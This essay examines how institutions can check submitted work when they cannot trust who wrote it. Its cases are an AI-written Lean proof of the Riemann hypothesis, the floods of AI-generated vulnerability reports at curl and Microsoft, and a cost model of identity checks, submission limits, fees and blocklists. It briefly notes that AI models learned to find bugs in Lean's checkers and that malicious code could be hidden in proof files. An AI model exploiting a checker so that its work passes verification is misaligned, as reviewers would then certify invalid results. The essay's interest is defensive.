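Mathematics offers the clearest case of work that can stand without its author. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Nobody could have read it all in a day, but the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they established:

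1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it.

None of the four depends on who Alpöge is, so an anonymous file would have passed too. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered with them. The final step was also quick. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker got through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

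People still have to trust the checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers this year, which led him to write a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls believing a result because Lean verified it "basically an appeal to authority". He is right, but anyone with a large enough computer can test Lean's result with another checker, whereas they have no similar test for an author's reputation.

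A more common problem is that the computer may have checked the wrong claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this quickly, but other statements take far more reading, such as one whose definitions fill about 5,600 lines. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume so.

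This difficulty did not arise with the Riemann hypothesis because experts had agreed on the statement beforehand. Very few institutions have an exact description of what they want before the work arrives.

### Work that is hard to check

Software tests show that a patch does what they check for, but not that it does nothing else. A reviewer looking for hidden malicious code has to imagine what an attacker might have done. Part of the xz backdoor wasn't even in the public repository.

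An article or a dataset can be consistent and still false, because its truth depends on events that the reviewer didn't see. An editor can't tell from a quotation whether the interview took place. She has to find the person quoted, which is how Margaux Blanchard's articles were discredited. A referee can recalculate every average in a paper, but the averages will still be right if the author invented the measurements. To check the measurements, somebody would have to repeat the experiment, which might take months.

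A large new feature is also difficult to assess because it may need years of repairs. A reviewer can inspect the code today but not the future repairs, so it matters whether the contributor will stay to make them. Proof of identity, such as a passport, doesn't show this, because people with verified identities also lose interest. A record of repairing earlier work is better evidence, although it is weaker now that agents can fix their own bugs.

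### What reviewing costs

Even when maintainers can check the work, they may not have time. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and each can take two to eight hours to check. A hundred reports at two hours each would occupy one person full time for five weeks.

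Large companies have the same problem. Ellis attended a talk about Microsoft's queue, which now receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but that is still 2,400 reports a month, more than Microsoft used to receive in total. Checking them takes at least 2,400 hours, or full-time work for about 15 engineers.

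Senders bear very little of this cost. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, so each finding would cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to review. Contrast Security sells security software and may have picked a dramatic case, but reviewing would still cost far more than scanning if the figures were off by a factor of ten.

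A submission can also be correct and still waste the reviewer's time. Saucer (2026), in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, describes receiving three AI-written pull requests for the same problem in one day at DataFusion, a database project. He could have given the problem to an agent himself. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years, but in *Moratorium* (2026) he announced that he would not look at any sent after 25 November until he had published updated lists of known errors. Reports were arriving faster than he could read them, and the vast majority of a random sample were repeats.

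Knowing the sender doesn't remove the need to review. In October curl joined a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects, and on 5 November it received a report of 45 suspected vulnerabilities. The maintainers had asked for the report and knew who sent it. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed five of the vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. The maintainers had to examine all 45 to tell which were real.

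Trust in a particular person can save some of that work. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that outsiders can't help sort real flaws from false ones unless the maintainers already trust them, since otherwise somebody has to check their verdicts too. Saucer doesn't require a handwritten description from people who can already merge code, because he trusts them to have reviewed their agents' work. This trust comes from experience with someone's judgment, which an identity document can't provide.

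AI can also save reviewers time. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He has Claude and ChatGPT review each one before he reads it closely, and they regularly find flaws that would have taken him hours to trace. He pays for this himself and still decides what to merge. His account is encouraging, but it comes from one experienced maintainer of one library. The tools also can't check an interview or a laboratory measurement.

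### curl's bug bounty

In April 2019, curl began offering bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. It paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and by January 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%, according to Stenberg's posts in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*. One report included a recording, made up by a person or a model, of a crash in a function that curl doesn't have.

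Stenberg first tried to deal with the senders, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), which reports on a talk Stenberg gave. People were asked on a form whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

curl ended its bounty on 31 January. Stenberg gave three reasons: AI-generated junk, worse reports from humans, and reporters who would rather exaggerate a flaw than help fix it. He hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive for bad reports. The evidence for this was mixed. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, saw no similar rise in junk. Money may have attracted the junk, but it doesn't explain why curl got so much more than they did, and Stenberg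 admitted that he didn't know why.

Reports did fall off in February. But curl had also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so Stenberg couldn't tell which change was responsible. GitHub's system worked poorly for the team, and daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that bad AI reports were no longer a problem. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and most were detailed and competent. Stenberg was already working 50-hour weeks plus late nights, and his wife had begun to worry about his health. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest. When it reopened in August, it received only seven in the first week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. By late October,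 it was getting about ten a day.

curl responded by asking people to report less serious flaws in public, where more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit them.

AI tools improved during the same months, so nobody can say how much ending the bounty improved report quality. Either way, identity checks would have helped curl much more in 2025 than in late 2026. They might have stopped people from returning under new names to report invented crashes. They would do little about ten plausible reports a day from people with no reason to hide their identity, and Stenberg finds that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones.

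### What a false identity adds to the cost

A simple model shows when checking senders can reduce unwanted submissions. Suppose a false identity costs *c* and lasts for *k* submissions before the institution blocks it or it reaches a limit. Each submission costs *m* to produce, has a probability *p* of acceptance, and is worth *V* to the sender if accepted. Over the identity's lifetime, the sender spends *c* + *km* and can expect to gain *kpV*. Dividing both by *k* shows that a submission pays when:

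*pV* > *m* + *c*/*k*

In a hypothetical case, a submission costs 10 cents to produce, has a 4% chance of acceptance and is worth $50 if accepted, so the sender's expected gain is $2 per submission before costs.

| Policy | Cost of an identity | Submissions per identity | Identity cost per submission | Expected profit per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | $60 | 100 | $0.60 | $1.30 |
| Stricter check at the door | $120 | 100 | $1.20 | $0.70 |
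| Limit on use | $60 | 3 | $20.00 | A loss of $18.10 |

The spammer still profits if the price of an identity doubles. To make the submissions unprofitable by raising the price alone, the institution would have to charge more than $190 per identity. It could instead leave the price at $60 and limit each identity to 31 submissions.

In the formula, halving *k* has the same effect as doubling *c*, but the two changes affect an honest newcomer very differently. A stricter check takes more of her time, money or privacy even if she only ever sends one patch, while a limit of three doesn't affect her until she wants to send a fourth. Institutions also have more control over limits than over the cost of an identity, since a fraudster can always look for the cheapest one they accept.

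Banning spammers also limits how many times they can use an identity, but only if reviewers notice bad work, so checking the sender depends partly on checking the work. If reviewers catch one bad submission in three and ban the sender, an identity lasts for three submissions on average. If they catch one in a hundred, it lasts for a hundred.

The model fits people who send many low-effort submissions for a small gain. It doesn't fit an attacker like Jia Tan, who needs only one identity. It fits account rental poorly when the account holder takes a share of the earnings, because the operator then pays little in advance. Some people also don't weigh the odds. Stenberg believes many reporters sincerely think a chatbot has found a real flaw because they asked it to find one. A higher cost may not deter them, but a limit would still cap how much they send.

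### Limits within a project or across a site

Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests went to 95 repositories, so a lifetime limit of one per project would have stopped only eight of them. If the identity behind the account had cost $60, it would have added about 63 cents to the cost of each of the remaining 95.

If GitHub had limited each new contributor to ten pull requests across the whole site in those two weeks, sending all 103 would have taken 11 identities. At $60 each, they would have cost $660, or about $6.40 per pull request. The limit would have raised the cost tenfold without checking anyone more strictly.

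But this works only if a new identity costs something. A limit multiplies the price of an identity, and another GitHub account is free.

Limits within a project are still useful for other reasons. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, explains that curl now allows each contributor two open pull requests so that people finish one properly before sending more. A site-wide limit would also restrict some honest people, such as a programmer who finds the same security flaw in fifty projects and wants to fix it everywhere. GitHub could let her ask for an exception, but somebody would have to read the request.

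### Deposits, fees and shared blocklists

Charging a fee for each submission avoids the problem of cheap identities, because a $5 fee adds $5 to the cost of every submission whether the sender uses one account or a hundred. A deposit has the same effect on anyone who expects to lose it.

In a comment on Brockmeier's article, a reader proposed charging $10 for each bug report and paying $20 if the bug was real. A sender would then need to be right more than half the time to make money. In 2025, when under 5% of curl's reports were real, the average reporter would have lost at least $9 per report, which might well have stopped the junk. But even in curl's better years, when 15% were real, the average loss would have been $7, so the scheme would have driven away many of the researchers the bounty was meant to attract.

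The result also depends heavily on which reports count as real. Anthropic's 45 reports would have cost $450 to submit. If only confirmed vulnerabilities counted, Anthropic would have got $100 back. If ordinary bugs counted as well, it would have received $820, so curl would have paid out $370 more than it took in and still had to sort through the reports. Submitters would probably dispute these decisions, since the project would be holding their money while it made them.

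Stenberg rejected an entrance fee when he closed the bounty. Charging people in many countries is complicated, refunds and disputed payments create more work, and a fee would keep out some people who have found real flaws. For a student in a poor country, ten dollars could be a day's wages, and she may not have a card that the system accepts. A deposit refunded to everyone who acts in good faith would be fairer, but she would still need the money in advance, and a maintainer would have to judge her good faith. Making the first submission free would help beginners, but people could avoid the fee by opening a new free account for each submission.

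Under a shared blocklist, newcomers need neither money nor a track record. A bad identity is usable for less time, because a ban in one project applies in all the others. Stenberg suspects that curl will eventually need a similar system based on how reporters have behaved elsewhere. But like a denunciation in Vouch, a listing harms an honest person with one account more than an operator who can open another.

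A mistaken entry on a shared ban list does the most damage to a beginner, who may have nothing else on her record. An established programmer has years of work to point to and colleagues who will object. Projects that share a list could reduce the harm by attaching the evidence to each entry, letting entries expire and hearing appeals. That work would need volunteers, probably the same people who are already behind on their reviews.
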